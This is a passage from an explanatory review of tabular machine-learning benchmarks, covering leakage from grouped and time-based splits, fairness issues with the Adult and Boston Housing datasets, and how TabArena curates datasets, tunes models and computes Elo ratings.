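| Duplicates together | 0% | 74.9% | 98.5% | 3.79 | 2.40 (XGBoost) |
| Publications together | 0% | 0% | 93.0% | 3.70 | 2.83 (XGBoost) |
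| Institutions together | 0% | 0% | 0% | 3.71 | 2.91 (network that reads material names) |
| By publication date | 0% | 0% | 74.1% | 4.56 | 3.19 (simple network) |

Keeping duplicates together makes the lookup table useless, but the other models can still benefit from similar cells in the same publication. Han and Zhou measured this benefit separately by holding the test cells and the number of training cells constant. Allowing other, non-duplicate cells from the test cell's publication into the training data lowered the error by 0.215 points, and allowing cells from the same institution lowered it by 0.106. The models' inputs did not include the names of publications or institutions, so the models must have relied on indirect signs of the source, such as its usual materials.

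Han and Zhou tested whether the random split at least ranks models correctly by repeating the splits ten times with seven tree-based models. Rankings from two random splits had a median correlation of 0.86, but the correlation between rankings from a random split and from one that kept institutions together was −0.25. The gap between the best and worst models was 0.09 points on the stricter split, compared with 0.20 on the random one, so their order matters less on the stricter split. But using the random split to choose a model would have been no better than picking one blindly.

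Han and Zhou also conclude that networks are better than trees at predicting cells from new institutions. Their evidence for this is weak, because the best network beat the best tree-based model by 0.022 points, with a margin of 0.057. The difference is clear on the split by date, where all six networks had lower errors than all seven tree-based models.

### Predicting later data

Rubachev and colleagues found a similar pattern in other data. For their TabReD benchmark, they assembled eight large timestamped datasets, four from Kaggle competitions and four from a technology company's services, including one for predicting how long a restaurant will take to cook an order. They made three time-based splits of each dataset and three random splits with the same numbers of training, validation and test rows. They trained XGBoost, two simple networks and a retrieval model on every split, with 15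 random seeds each.

Scores were generally worse on later data and varied more from seed to seed. The ranking also changed, and XGBoost's lead over the networks shrank on most of the datasets. Rubachev and colleagues suggest that XGBoost may have benefited from leakage through time in the random splits.

The solar cell results suggest another explanation. Average efficiency rose over the years, from 10.5% in the training data to 13.6% in the test data. Tree-based models build their predictions from the outcomes in their training data, and none of them predicted above 19.4%, while the networks went up to 21.8%. When Han and Zhou corrected each model's average error with a single constant, trees and networks did equally well. The trees' disadvantage in that dataset therefore came from failing to follow the trend, and a random split hides this weakness because it puts later cells in the training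 data. TabReD's comparison can't separate the two explanations, since a random split both provides neighbouring rows and removes the trend.

Retrieval models had beaten strong boosted trees on earlier benchmarks, but on TabReD's time-based splits they had worse average ranks (5.6 and 6.0) than a plain network (5.0). They may have benefited from related rows in random splits. TabReD's tables also have far more columns than most earlier ones, which may make similar rows harder to find. Rubachev and colleagues consider both causes likely.

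### BeyondArena: one benchmark for three kinds of task

*Beyond IID* (2026) introduced BeyondArena, a benchmark with random, time-based and grouped splits for different datasets. Its curators examined 1,128 datasets and kept 142. They chose each kind of split according to how someone would use the model, and give the example of two people with the same table of bank transactions. Alice wants to find undetected fraud among past transactions. Her training data come from the same period, so a random split suits her. Bob wants to stop fraud as it happens, so he needs a test on later transactions. A random split would overstate how well some models work for Bob, and a time-based split would understate how well they work for Alice.

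Grouped tasks come in two forms. In the first, all rows in a group share a label. For example, all of a customer's transactions are labelled by whether the customer is a fraudster. In the second, each row has its own label, but the model must work for a new source, such as a hospital absent from the training data.

The benchmark compares 11 models, including three pretrained ones. The type of model that did best depended on the data:

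- **Random splits and small tables.** The pretrained models did best. Over the whole benchmark, they were significantly better than all others on half of the datasets, and at least one of them equalled the best conventional model on another 20%.
- **Grouped splits.** Conventional models did better after tuning and combining several settings.
- **More than 100,000 training rows.** Conventional models did better here too. Two of the pretrained models did not run on these tables, so they received the score of a random forest with default settings.
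- **Time-based splits.** The pretrained models trailed on average, but mainly because of size. Of the datasets with time-based splits, 57% had more than 100,000 training rows, compared with 8% of the others.

When the analysis considered all these properties together, only large size and grouped splits were still significantly associated with poor results for the pretrained models. Several of the researchers work for Prior Labs, which develops such models, and some of them helped create one of those tested. The finding that these models do worse on grouped data is more credible because it goes against the researchers' interest.

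BeyondArena also used random splits on two grouped datasets. Kendall's $\tau$ between the two model rankings was 0.49 for one dataset and 0.60 for the other. Since $\tau$ is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones, 20 to 25% of model pairs changed order. Two datasets are too few to say how large the effect usually is.

On grouped data, too, the ranking depends on more than using the right split. If each row has its own label, BeyondArena removes the column that identifies the group, so that models don't fit particular groups. Leaving the column in changed the ranking even more ($\tau$ = 0.43), and one pretrained model, TabPFN-2.6, improved substantially.

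*TabPFN-3.5* (2026), the report on a later model in the same series, ranks that model first overall on BeyondArena. Tuned networks still lead on grouped, time-based and large datasets, but the new model matches the best of them on grouped and time-based datasets with up to 100,000 rows. For grouped tasks where each row has its own label, however, the TabPFN models received the group identifier, which models don't receive under BeyondArena's own procedure. This need not be a leak, because the identifier of a new hospital, for example, normally reveals no labels (the patient numbers in KDD Cup 2008 were an exception). But it does mean that the new grouped scores aren't directly comparable with the original ones, even on the same test rows.

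### Building a grouped or time-based split

To build a grouped split, the researcher needs a column that identifies which rows belong together. The software then assigns whole groups, rather than single rows, to folds, while keeping the folds similar in size and in the proportion of each class. Finally, it should check that no group appears in both the training and test data. Ivchenko's script does this and publishes the number of shared patients, which is zero, along with the list of slices.

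For a time-based split, the researcher chooses a cut-off date and a period to predict. Everything before the cut-off goes into training, and the period after it is the test set. Moving the cut-off back gives further splits, but each has less training data. BeyondArena stops adding splits when fewer than half of the rows would remain for training.

The inner splits used to choose settings should be grouped or time-based in the same way as the outer split. Otherwise the researcher chooses settings that work well for patients the model has already seen, then tests them on new patients. In BeyondArena, replacing the grouped and time-based inner splits with random ones did not change the ranking of the models but made their test scores slightly worse on average.

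OpenML's splits file lists individual rows, so the format could hold such splits as easily as random ones. Often a bigger obstacle is that the dataset lacks the information needed to make them. The solar-cell archive did not record laboratories, so Han and Zhou had to infer each publication's institution from the corresponding author's address, which they managed for 94.7% of 4,683 publications. Rubachev and colleagues' audit found 38 benchmark datasets that need dates but lack them, and those dates may be impossible to recover.

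Another cost is precision. Ivchenko's test set has 1,051 slices but only ten patients. If the scores of two slices from the same patient have a correlation of $\rho$, then $n$ slices with $m$ per patient are worth about

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent slices. With 105 slices per patient and a correlation of 0.5, the 1,051 slices are worth about 20. A mixed split contains the same related slices, so its apparent precision says little about new patients.

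This makes it even more important that all methods use the same split. In the solar-cell study, a model's error typically varied by 0.05 to 0.08 points between grouped splits of the same kind, but the difference between a model and the baseline on the same split varied by only 0.02 points.

Repeating the splits reduces the uncertainty but takes computing time. BeyondArena uses up to 60 outer splits per dataset, and the whole study cost about $50,000 and used more than 16 years of machine time. BeyondArena also offers a subset of the splits that needs about a fifth of the computation and gives similar rankings on each dataset.

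Replacing a leaking split also makes the old results obsolete. If OpenML created a time-based version of Task 219, nobody could rescore the stored predictions for it, because the models that produced them had trained on rows from after the test period. Researchers would have to retrain every method.

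## The Adult income task: what one target and one score leave out

Even with a sound split, a task's results depend on what its creator chose to predict. When the rows are people, those results can also hide large differences between groups. The standard example is Adult, a table of 1994 US census records used to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. The dataset's page, UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Adult* (1996), lists 48,842 rows and 14 input columns, including education, occupation, race and sex. Barry Becker, who extracted the records, kept only people over 16 who did some paid work and had an income above $100.

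Adult became popular among researchers of algorithmic fairness, who study whether models treat groups such as men and women differently. In *Retiring Adult*, Ding, Hardt and colleagues (2021) counted more than 300 fairness papers that used it. Bischl and colleagues also included it in OpenML100, a general benchmark suite, as Task 7592, so everyone who runs the suite uses the $50,000 threshold. They can't change the threshold because the dataset records only whether each person's income exceeds it, not the income itself.

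The definition of income was a choice too. UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Census-Income (KDD)* (2000) describes a related dataset whose target comes from total personal income rather than Adult's adjusted gross income, and warns that the two targets may behave differently.

### Recovering the incomes

To test other thresholds, Ding and colleagues had to find the original incomes. Adult's documentation gives the source only as the "1994 Census database", which could mean several surveys. They traced it to the annual supplement of the Current Population Survey, which has more than 400 candidate variables. They matched Adult's columns one at a time, accepting a survey variable only if every row in Adult had a survey record identical on that column and all those already matched. This worked for 13 of the 15 columns, including the target. Of the other two, country of birth matched almost perfectly,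 and the last was a statistical weight that doesn't describe the person. The reconstructed dataset has 49,531 rows and includes actual incomes.

The median income in 1994 was $26,000. The $50,000 threshold was at the 76th percentile for the whole population, the 88th for Black people and the 89th for women. A logistic regression trained on Adult is 85% accurate overall, 91.4% accurate for Black people and 92.7% accurate for women. These results are unusual, because models often do worse on historically disadvantaged groups.

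The high accuracy for women comes mostly from the threshold. *TABFAIRGDT* (2025), a paper on generating fairer artificial data, gives the proportions of men and women above and below it in a version of Adult with about 45,000 rows. Combining them with the accuracies above gives this comparison:

| | Women | Men | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of rows | 32.5% | 67.5% | 100% |
| Income above $50,000 | 11.4% | 31.2% | 24.8% |
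| Accuracy of always answering "no" | 88.6% | 68.8% | 75.2% |
| Accuracy of logistic regression | 92.7% | about 81% | 85% |

Compared with always answering "no", the regression makes about 36% fewer errors for women and 40% fewer for men, so it isn't better at predicting women's incomes. With the threshold this high, "no" is a safer guess for women than for men.

### Moving the threshold

Two common fairness measures compare how often a model answers "yes" in each group. Demographic parity requires the same rate of "yes" in every group. Equal opportunity requires the same rate among people whose true answer is "yes". With $A$ for the group, $Y$ for the true answer and $\hat Y$ for the prediction, these rates are

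$$P(\hat Y = 1 \mid A = a) \qquad\text{and}\qquad P(\hat Y = 1 \mid Y = 1,\, A = a).$$

Ding and colleagues moved the threshold in steps from $6,000 to about $70,000 and trained boosted trees at each one. Accuracy and the gaps between groups on both measures varied substantially. They also applied three fairness methods, one that changes the data before training, one that constrains the training, and one that adjusts the predictions afterwards. Achieving demographic parity reduced accuracy much more with a threshold near $25,000 than with one near $50,000. Researchers who test a method only on Adult may therefore underestimate how much it would reduce accuracy elsewhere.

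The trade-off between the two measures also changed. When the second method enforced demographic parity, the gap in equal opportunity grew steadily as the threshold rose. At high thresholds, so few people had a true answer of "yes" that the methods were hard to compare on equal opportunity.

### Five replacement tasks

Ding and colleagues built new tasks from the American Community Survey, which the Census Bureau sends to about 3.5 million households a year. These are the national versions for 2018:

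| Task | What the model must predict | Rows | Accuracy of the most common answer | Accuracy of boosted trees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACSIncome | income above $50,000 | 1,664,500 | 63.1% | 79.7% |
| ACSPublicCoverage | public health insurance, among people under 65 with low incomes | 1,138,289 | 70.2% | 78.5% |
| ACSMobility | same address a year ago, among people aged 18 to 35 | 620,937 | 73.6% | 75.7% |
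| ACSEmployment | being employed | 3,236,107 | 56.7% | 78.5% |
| ACSTravelTime | commute of more than 20 minutes | 1,466,648 | 56.3% | 65.0% |

Their software, folktables, also provides each task for every state and year from 2014 to 2018, and lets users define other targets. ACSIncome keeps the $50,000 threshold so that it can replace Adult, but about 37% of the people in it earn more than that, compared with 25% in Adult.

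The results for single states show how little one dataset can establish. Adjusting predictions to achieve demographic parity reduced accuracy by less than 1 point in some states and by nearly 5 in others. A model that satisfied parity in one state could violate it in another. The gaps between groups were more stable over time, hardly changing when models trained on 2014 data were tested on later years, although accuracy fell slightly.

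More data did not remove the disparities. In the 1994 reconstruction, boosted trees correctly classified 58.0% of White high earners and 46.5% of Black high earners, a gap of 11.5 points. In ACSIncome, with 32 times as many rows, the gap was 14.8 points. This doesn't show that disparities grew, because the income threshold fell at a different point in each income distribution.

### What an average hides

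Suppose that 90% of the test rows belong to a group on which a model is 95% accurate, and 10% to a group on which it is 70% accurate. The reported accuracy is

$$0.9 \times 95\% + 0.1 \times 70\% = 92.5\%.$$

A model with 92.5% accuracy on both groups would get the same score. If a new version reached 96% on the large group but fell to 62% on the small one, the reported accuracy would rise to 92.6%, and a leaderboard would show an improvement.

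OpenML's server calculates precision and recall for each class, but on Adult the classes are the two income levels, not demographic groups. Vanschoren and colleagues also offer the stored predictions through the programming interface. A researcher could match these by row number with the sex column and calculate separate scores for women and men, even for runs uploaded years ago. With ten-fold cross-validation, the scores would cover all of the roughly 16,000 women in the table.

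Scores for small groups are much less certain. In *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness*, Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues (2025) trained XGBoost on 20 random splits each of Adult and COMPAS, a dataset for predicting whether criminal defendants will reoffend within two years. They then applied a common rule that counts it as a violation when a group's rate of favourable predictions differs from everyone else's by more than 10 percentage points. For one small group in COMPAS, this happened in about half of the splits.

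They propose a significance test that takes the size of the group into account. If half of all people get an unfavourable prediction, at least nine members of a group of ten must get one for the test to find a disadvantage. If 90% of all people get one, the test cannot find a disadvantage in a group of fewer than 35, even if every member gets one. The test also detected a disparity in a large group in Adult that the 10-point rule had missed. For the small COMPAS group, it found no significant difference on any split. But the test can hardly ever find a difference in a small group, so this consistency is to be expected and is not evidence that the model treats the group equally.

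### Rankings of fairness methods

The choice of data also affects which fairness method looks best. In *Bias Begins with Data*, Simson, Fabris and colleagues (2025) compared seven fairness methods with ordinary logistic regression on 44 datasets. Different choices of sensitive column produced 136 scenarios, and running all eight methods on five splits of each produced 5,440 models. The ranking varied considerably, and no method was consistently best. Many of the interventions changed a score by no more than 0.01.

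Simson and colleagues changed the random seed together with the split, so their results don't separate the two effects. In the experiments in *TABFAIRGDT*, scores varied much more between splits than between repeated runs on one split. Some researchers therefore average over many splits. *Software Fairness Dilemma* (2025), for example, runs each method on 20 random splits, with 70% of the data for training and 30% for testing. But other researchers need the same 20 splits to compare their methods row by row. Simson and colleagues call standard splits critical for reproducing fairness research, and their software supplies them.

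### Hiding the sensitive column

An OpenML task can name sensitive columns to mask, such as sex. A model then can't use sex directly, but other columns may reveal it. In Adult, the family relationship column includes the values "Husband" and "Wife".

Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026), in *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?*, trained a model on Adult without giving it the group column. A second program could still identify the group from the model's internal representation of each person, with an AUC of 0.93. Simson and colleagues found that the results of all seven fairness methods depended partly on how well the other columns predict the sensitive one.

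A benchmark can also mask a column instead of deleting it, hiding it from the model but keeping it for scoring. Nobody can calculate scores by group without knowing which group each person belongs to. One participant in *Replacing the Boston Housing Prices dataset* (2017), a discussion among scikit-learn users and developers, defended keeping ethnicity in data for this reason.

### Fairness measures that conflict

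Scores by group still don't determine which of them should be equal. Take the proportions of high earners in Adult, 31.2% of men and 11.4% of women, and a model that makes errors at the same rates for both. It recognises 80% of high earners and wrongly answers "yes" for 10% of everyone else. It therefore satisfies equal opportunity, and also equalised odds, which requires equal rates for both kinds of error. The other results differ:

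| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Share who get a "yes" | 32% | 18% |
| Share of "yes" answers that are right | 78% | 51% |

The model violates demographic parity, and its positive predictions are correct much less often for women. Better probabilities could not solve the problem. A model is calibrated for each group if, for example, 70% of the people in that group to whom it gives a probability of 70% turn out to be positive. Ding and colleagues point out that when groups have different proportions of positives, only a perfect model can be calibrated for each group and also have equal error rates across groups.

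Even a perfect model would violate demographic parity on Adult. A group's rate of "yes" answers can differ from its true proportion of high earners by at most the model's error rate on that group. If both groups have the same rate of "yes" answers, their error rates $e_m$ and $e_w$ must therefore satisfy

$$e_m + e_w \;\ge\; |31.2\% - 11.4\%| = 19.8\%.$$

Parikh and colleagues measured such conflicts by making a model's internal representation as similar as possible between groups, either overall or separately among people with the same true answer. These are their results on Adult:

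| Training | AUC | Gap in rate of "yes" | Gap in error rates (equalised odds) | Gap in precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.18 |
| Similar overall | 0.79 | 0.04 | 0.40 | 0.49 |
| Similar among people with the same answer | 0.86 | 0.17 | 0.08 | 0.40 |

This experiment used data with half of the high earners removed from the group that had fewer of them, so the conflict is probably stronger than in the original data. The conflict also varies between datasets. In COMPAS, making the groups similar overall reduced the gap in the rate of "yes" answers from 0.21 to 0.02 and the gap in error rates from 0.15 to 0.11.

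Which gap matters most depends on what someone does with the predictions. Rejecting a borrower who would repay causes a different harm from granting a loan the borrower can't repay. Adult gives no basis for ranking the gaps, because no real decision depends on predicting a person's income in 1994. Simson and colleagues list "contrived prediction tasks" among the known problems of the most popular fairness datasets, which include Adult.

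### Accurate labels of unfair pay

The labels may record discrimination. If an employer paid a man $55,000 and a woman $45,000 for the same work, Adult would correctly label him as earning over $50,000 and her as not. A model that gave the same answer for both would get one wrong, while one that reproduced the difference in pay would get a perfect score.

Equal opportunity has the same weakness, because it counts only people whose recorded answer is "yes", and the underpaid woman isn't one of them. Demographic parity doesn't use the labels, but it can't distinguish unfair pay from other reasons for a difference in income.

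### The withdrawal of Boston Housing

Developers withdrew the Boston Housing dataset over a problem of this kind. It has 506 rows, each for an area in or around Boston, and the target is the median value of the area's homes. Harrison and Rubinfeld published it in 1978 in a study of how much people would pay for cleaner air. Machine learning researchers later adopted it as a standard regression task.

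One of its 13 input columns, named B, is calculated from the proportion of Black residents, $b$:

$$B = 1000\,(b - 0.63)^2.$$

*Revisiting the Boston Housing Dataset*, a guide from the fairness software project Fairlearn, explains that Harrison and Rubinfeld assumed White buyers' prejudice would lower house prices as the proportion of Black residents rose from a low level, but that prices would be higher where the proportion was very high. They gave no evidence for a turning point at 63%.

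The formula also loses information. An area with 26% Black residents and one with 100% both get a B value of 136.9, so nobody can reliably use B to check how a model performs in areas with different populations. Fairlearn warns that deleting B isn't enough, because another column, the percentage of residents the study classed as "lower status", may act as a proxy for it.

In 2017, a user asked scikit-learn's developers to replace the Boston Housing dataset. One person in the discussion refused, arguing that it was wrong "to pretend that social problems do not exist". That argument is stronger for Adult, which records race as a separate category, than for Boston Housing, where the formula obscures it. According to *About the Boston housing prices dataset* (2020), the developers had removed Boston Housing from the library's examples and tests by October 2020. *sklearn.datasets.load_boston*,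 the documentation of the function that loaded the dataset, announced that the function would be removed in version 1.2 and recommended housing data from California or Ames, Iowa, instead.

*TabArena* later excluded datasets whose tasks raise ethical concerns, giving Boston Housing as an example. But a dataset withdrawn from one library can remain available elsewhere. *boston housing*, a documentation page for the deep-learning library Keras, still describes a function for loading it, now with a warning. During the discussion, Adrin (2020) had predicted in *About the Boston housing prices dataset* that some people would keep using the copy on OpenML.

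## TabArena: a benchmark that is revised after release

The developers of scikit-learn could remove Boston Housing because they maintain the library and keep releasing new versions. Most benchmarks have no such maintainers. In 2025 OpenML-CC18 still had its 72 tasks, including "electricity", and new papers were still copying TabZilla's under-tuned baselines.

*TabArena* proposes to run a benchmark like a software project, with version numbers, named maintainers who correct reported faults, and published rules for outside contributions of datasets or models. Version 0.1, from 2025, compared 16 types of model on 51 datasets. Its seven creators trained about 25 million models, using about 15 years of machine time.

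### From 1,053 datasets to 51

The curators started with 1,053 datasets from 14 earlier benchmarks and kept those that met ten criteria:

1. No other dataset in the benchmark poses the same task.
2. A random split suits the task, because the rows are IID.
3. The data did not start out as images, text or another form for which specialised models exist.
4. The data come from the real world, not from a formula or simulation.
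5. Someone published the data for a real prediction problem.
6. The training sets have between 500 and 250,000 rows.
7. A version exists without harmful preprocessing, such as an irreversible leak.
8. The licence allows scientific use.
9. A program can download the data automatically.
10. The task raises no obvious ethical concerns.

Software could check only for duplicates and size. The other criteria required someone to look at each dataset, and often to read the paper that introduced it. Few datasets from the well-known benchmarks passed:

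| Benchmark | Datasets | Kept |
|---|---|---|
| OpenML-CC18 | 72 | 9 |
| AutoML Benchmark | 104 | 15 |
| TabZilla | 196 | 13 |
| Grinsztajn and colleagues | 47 | 12 |
| TabReD | 8 | 0 |

TabArena's 51 datasets include only one of CC18's six software-defect tasks, and they leave out "electricity" and all six of CC18's versions of the same handwritten digits. The number of datasets kept from each earlier benchmark depends on their fit with TabArena's purpose as well as their quality. None remain from TabReD because all of its tasks need time-based splits, which version 0.1 doesn't cover. Of the 119 datasets that met every other criterion, 68 were excluded because they were not IID. The same team later built BeyondArena for such data. Licence restrictions also ruled out promising datasets, mostly from Kaggle.

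Some decisions about which datasets to include are debatable. The curators meant to exclude data whose source and preprocessing they couldn't judge, but the 51 datasets include "anneal", the dataset of OpenML's Task 1. Their bibliography lists its author as "Unknown". The curators publish their notes on every dataset and invite objections, so critics can at least see the reasons for a decision and ask for a change in the next version.

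### One name for different data

The curators also found that earlier benchmarks had often used different data under the same name, partly because OpenML's version numbers were misleading. Some had merged a target's classes into two, removed columns or changed the target. Comparing scores on one dataset across these benchmarks was therefore often invalid.

TabArena's curators looked for the rawest available version of each dataset and published the collection as OpenML suite 457. The suite includes "anneal" as dataset 46906, with task number 363614. That task and Task 1 both have 898 rows, but their splits differ, so a paper has to cite the task number for its scores to be comparable.

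### How TabArena tunes and tests a model

For datasets with fewer than 2,500 rows, TabArena repeats three-fold cross-validation ten times, which gives 30 outer splits. Larger datasets get three repeats, or nine splits, because chance matters less there. Within each outer training set, the procedure is as follows:

1. Take the model's default settings and 200 random ones.
2. Train each setting on eight inner folds, and average the eight models' predictions for the test rows.
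3. Choose the setting with the best validation score. This is the "tuned" result.
4. Combine several settings into a weighted average, chosen for its validation score. This is the "tuned and ensembled" result.

This requires up to $201 \times 8 \times 9 = 14{,}472$ trainings per model on a larger dataset and 48,240 on a small one, compared with at most 300 in TabZilla. Step 2 does not apply to pretrained models, because they use all the training rows at once. Two of them, TabICL and TabDPT, ran only with default settings.

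Each setting has a limit of one hour per outer split, which covers all eight inner folds. Fewer than 1% of settings reached this limit. One model, the Explainable Boosting Machine, ran past it, which helped it slightly. TabArena does not prescribe hardware, so the limit allows more training on a faster machine.

TabArena draws each model's 200 settings only once, so the results don't show how much a different draw would change them. The protocol also leaves out new columns that a person might add, like the ride duration that helped so much with the taxi data.

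### Elo ratings

TabArena ranks models by Elo, a rating system that originated in chess. Each dataset serves as a match between every two models, and the one with the lower error wins. If models A and B have ratings $R_A$ and $R_B$, the expected share of datasets on which A wins is

$$E_A = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}.$$

A lead of 100 points means an expected win rate of about 64%, and a lead of 400 points means 91%. Only differences between ratings matter, so the maintainers fix the scale by giving a random forest with default settings a rating of 1,000.

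Like an average rank, an Elo rating ignores the size of each win. The maintainers accept this because it gives every dataset equal weight, whether its errors are large or small. For readers who care about size, they also publish a measure called improvability. If a model has error $e$ on a dataset and the best model has error $e_{\text{best}}$, it is

$$\frac{e - e_{\text{best}}}{e} \times 100\%,$$

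averaged over all datasets, and lower is better. The two measures can disagree. In version 0.1, LightGBM (tuned and ensembled) had a higher Elo than CatBoost, 1,527 against 1,482, but CatBoost had the better improvability, 7.6% against 8.3%. LightGBM won more often, while CatBoost stayed closer to the best result.

Like average ranks, Elo ratings depend on which other models take part. Suppose that A and B each beat the other on 50 of 100 datasets. With only these two models, their ratings are equal. If a third model, C, loses to A on 90 datasets but to B on only 60, ratings fitted to all the results put A about 77 points above B. That gap implies that A beats B 61% of the time, although it still does so on only half the datasets. For choosing between two particular models, their direct comparison, which TabArena also publishes, is therefore a better guide.

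### Rankings with and without ensembling

The ratings from version 0.1 show how much the treatment of a model matters:

| Model | Default | Tuned | Tuned and ensembled |
|---|---|---|---|
| RealMLP (neural network) | 1,238 | 1,342 | 1,564 |
| TabM (neural network) | 1,343 | 1,447 | 1,541 |
| LightGBM (boosted trees) | 1,197 | 1,446 | 1,527 |
| CatBoost (boosted trees) | 1,427 | 1,469 | 1,482 |
| XGBoost (boosted trees) | 1,225 | 1,404 | 1,440 |

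With tuning alone, CatBoost leads, as it did in TabZilla. Combining several settings adds only 13 points to CatBoost's rating but 222 to RealMLP's, moving RealMLP from last to first among these five. Two networks then hold the top places, so whether boosted trees or networks win depends on whether a benchmark tests single settings or combinations.

Holdout validation also distorts the results. The creators used saved predictions to work out how each model would have done with a holdout instead of eight inner folds. Every model did much worse, and the comparison favoured models that already combine several predictions internally. This agrees with the re-examination of TabZilla, in which TabM, a model of that kind, gained least from switching to five folds.

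However, the combinations are slow to make predictions. The combined RealMLP takes about 10 seconds to predict 1,000 rows, compared with half a second for the single tuned version and 0.08 seconds for tuned CatBoost. In *TabPack*, Gorishniy, Kotelnikov and colleagues (2026) object that training models separately and combining them afterwards can make the result less efficient and less practical, particularly in production. They have an interest in the question, since TabPack is their own method for training many networks together. But the objection is reasonable, because a company that must answer thousands of requests a second may be better off with a model from the "tuned" column.

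Pretrained models need a separate comparison because some could not run on every dataset. TabPFNv2 accepts at most 10,000 training rows, 500 columns and 10 classes, which leaves 33 of the 51 datasets, and it was clearly the best model on those. For the other 18, the overall table gives it the default random forest's score. TabPFNv2 came first on 11 datasets, more than any other entry, but its overall rating was only 1,405, which reflects its size limits more than its accuracy within them.

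TabArena's creators also combined models of different types into an ensemble, which outperformed every individual model. They therefore call the contest between tree-based models and neural networks a false dichotomy. Some neural networks received more weight in the ensemble than their own results justified, probably because they had overfitted the validation data.

### How often the leaders really differ

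In version 0.1, RealMLP was rated 23 points above TabM, which means an expected win rate of 53% against it. The 95% intervals for their ratings mostly overlap, at 1,507 to 1,637 for RealMLP and 1,480 to 1,615 for TabM.

Oh, whose three checks most pairs of top models on tabular leaderboards failed, also applied an ordinary significance test to the same pairs. The data are from TabArena's leaderboard in December 2025. For each type of task, Oh took the 20 models with the best average score, which form 190 pairs, and compared each pair with the Wilcoxon test that Demšar recommends for two methods:

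| Type of task | Datasets | Pairs with a significant difference (p < 0.05) | Gap between first and second place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two classes | 30 | 44% | 0.0001 in AUC |
| More than two classes | 8 | 7% | 0.0012 in log loss |
| Regression | 13 | 38% | 91.2 in RMSE |

The test therefore found no significant difference between most pairs of leading models. For tasks with more than two classes, 7% is barely above the 5% expected by chance if all the models were equally good. But eight datasets are very few for this test. A model that wins on six of them reaches significance only if its two losses are the smallest of the eight differences. The low figure therefore mainly shows that the benchmark can't separate these models, which may still differ. Some pairs may also be one model with two kinds of tuning, since the leaderboard lists these separately.

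The regression results need more caution. RMSE is in the units of the target, and Oh averages it over all 13 datasets, so a dataset of house prices in dollars can outweigh all the others. If a single dataset decided every comparison, the standardised gap between two models would always be about $1/\sqrt{13} \approx 0.28$. Oh reports an average gap of 0.28, with hardly any variation between pairs. The model with the best average RMSE may therefore be the best on only one dataset. The Wilcoxon test is less affected because it uses only the order of the differences, though that order also depends on the units. Elo avoids the problem because it counts only wins.

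### How a new model gets in

On OpenML, a participant uploads predictions and the server scores them. A developer who wants a model on TabArena's leaderboard starts by opening a request in the project's public code repository. The developer must then provide:

- public code in TabArena's standard format that passes its automatic tests
- default settings and a range of settings for tuning
- promising results on TabArena-Lite, a smaller version with one outer split per dataset
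- a contact for later problems with the code.

A maintainer reviews the submitted model's code. If the submitter didn't invent the model, they should also ask its inventors to confirm that the implementation is correct. According to the leaderboard's description, TabArena's maintainers try to get the best performance from each model, with its inventors' help where possible. The maintainers may later drop a model that no longer works or that newer models consistently beat.

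RelBench, a benchmark for databases with several linked tables, is closer to OpenML. According to RelBench's *Submit your results*, participants attach one file of predictions per task to a public form, a program scores the files against the official test tables, and a maintainer approves the entry. Participants can also run the scoring program on their own machines and see their test scores as often as they like before they submit.

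Scoring uploaded predictions is quick and works for any method, but it doesn't show how someone made the predictions. A reviewer who reads the code can find a model that uses test rows in its preprocessing or a baseline with a bug, but every entry takes an expert's time. Ten months after the leaderboard's launch, the history of TabArena's leaderboard files listed 49 changes by only two people. Reading the code also can't reveal whether a developer chose a model's default settings by their results on the 51 public datasets or pretrained the model on those datasets. The creators acknowledge both risks and hope to limit them by continuing to update the benchmark.

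The TabArena paper also suggests that a new model deserves publication if it significantly outperforms the others on at least one dataset in TabArena-Lite. This rule is too lenient. If a new model is no better than a single rival, and each of the 51 datasets gets its own two-sided test at the 5% level, the model has about a 73% chance of at least one significant win. Researchers who follow the rule should confirm the win on the remaining splits and correct for the number of tests.

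### The maintainers' own models

Six of TabArena's seven creators declared competing interests. David Holzmüller helped create RealMLP and TabICL. Lennart Purucker and Frank Hutter helped create TabPFNv2, and Hutter is affiliated with Prior Labs. Purucker, Nick Erickson and Prateek Mutalik Desai develop AutoGluon, which includes two of the simpler networks in the comparison and is TabArena's reference for what a practitioner can easily achieve. Erickson and David Salinas created TabRepo, the collection of results that TabArena grew from. Purucker is also a core contributor to OpenML.

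The winners of version 0.1 thus included the creators' own work. RealMLP had the highest overall rating, and TabPFNv2 was best on small datasets. RealMLP's inventors supplied its range of settings, while the creators adapted the ranges for the three boosted-tree programs from earlier research. This difference could matter, but it need not have hurt the trees, whose ranges are well tested. The creators also openly criticise RealMLP for overfitting its validation data. Since the code and predictions are public, anyone can check for bias by running LightGBM with a different range and comparing the results.

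### The leaderboard in 2026

TabArena's maintainers have so far updated it regularly, as they promised. In August 2026, its Hugging Face page showed that the leaderboard had changed within the previous week and described the rankings as covering "IID and beyond". Codesota's *Tabular Machine Learning* has a copy of version 0.1.4 from 10 June 2026, which lists 64 entries, up from the original 44. In that version, AutoGluon led with a rating of 1,695 after four hours of training. TabPFN-3, a pretrained model from Prior Labs, had 1,673 without any tuning, and other pretrained models took the next three places. RealMLP, the earlier leader, had 1,513.

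The old models' ratings had changed as well:

| Model (tuned and ensembled) | Rating in version 0.1 | Rating in version 0.1.4 |
|---|---|---|
| TabM | 1,541 | 1,447 |
| LightGBM | 1,527 | 1,433 |
| CatBoost | 1,482 | 1,417 |
| XGBoost | 1,440 | 1,375 |

LightGBM lost 94 points, although it probably hadn't changed. Its published training and prediction times are the same in both versions, which suggests that nobody had rerun it. Codesota doesn't explain the drop, but new, stronger competitors are a likely cause. A rating of 1,480 reported in a paper would therefore have beaten LightGBM's in June 2026 but not in 2025.

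The amount of computation a revision requires depends on what changes. Adding a model or removing a dataset leaves the old predictions valid, and anyone can recalculate all the ratings together from the stored results. If the maintainers add a dataset or repair a leaking column, someone has to retrain every old model on that dataset, up to 48,240 times for each type of model if the dataset is small. Researchers without the computing resources to do this will have to drop some of the older models from the comparison.

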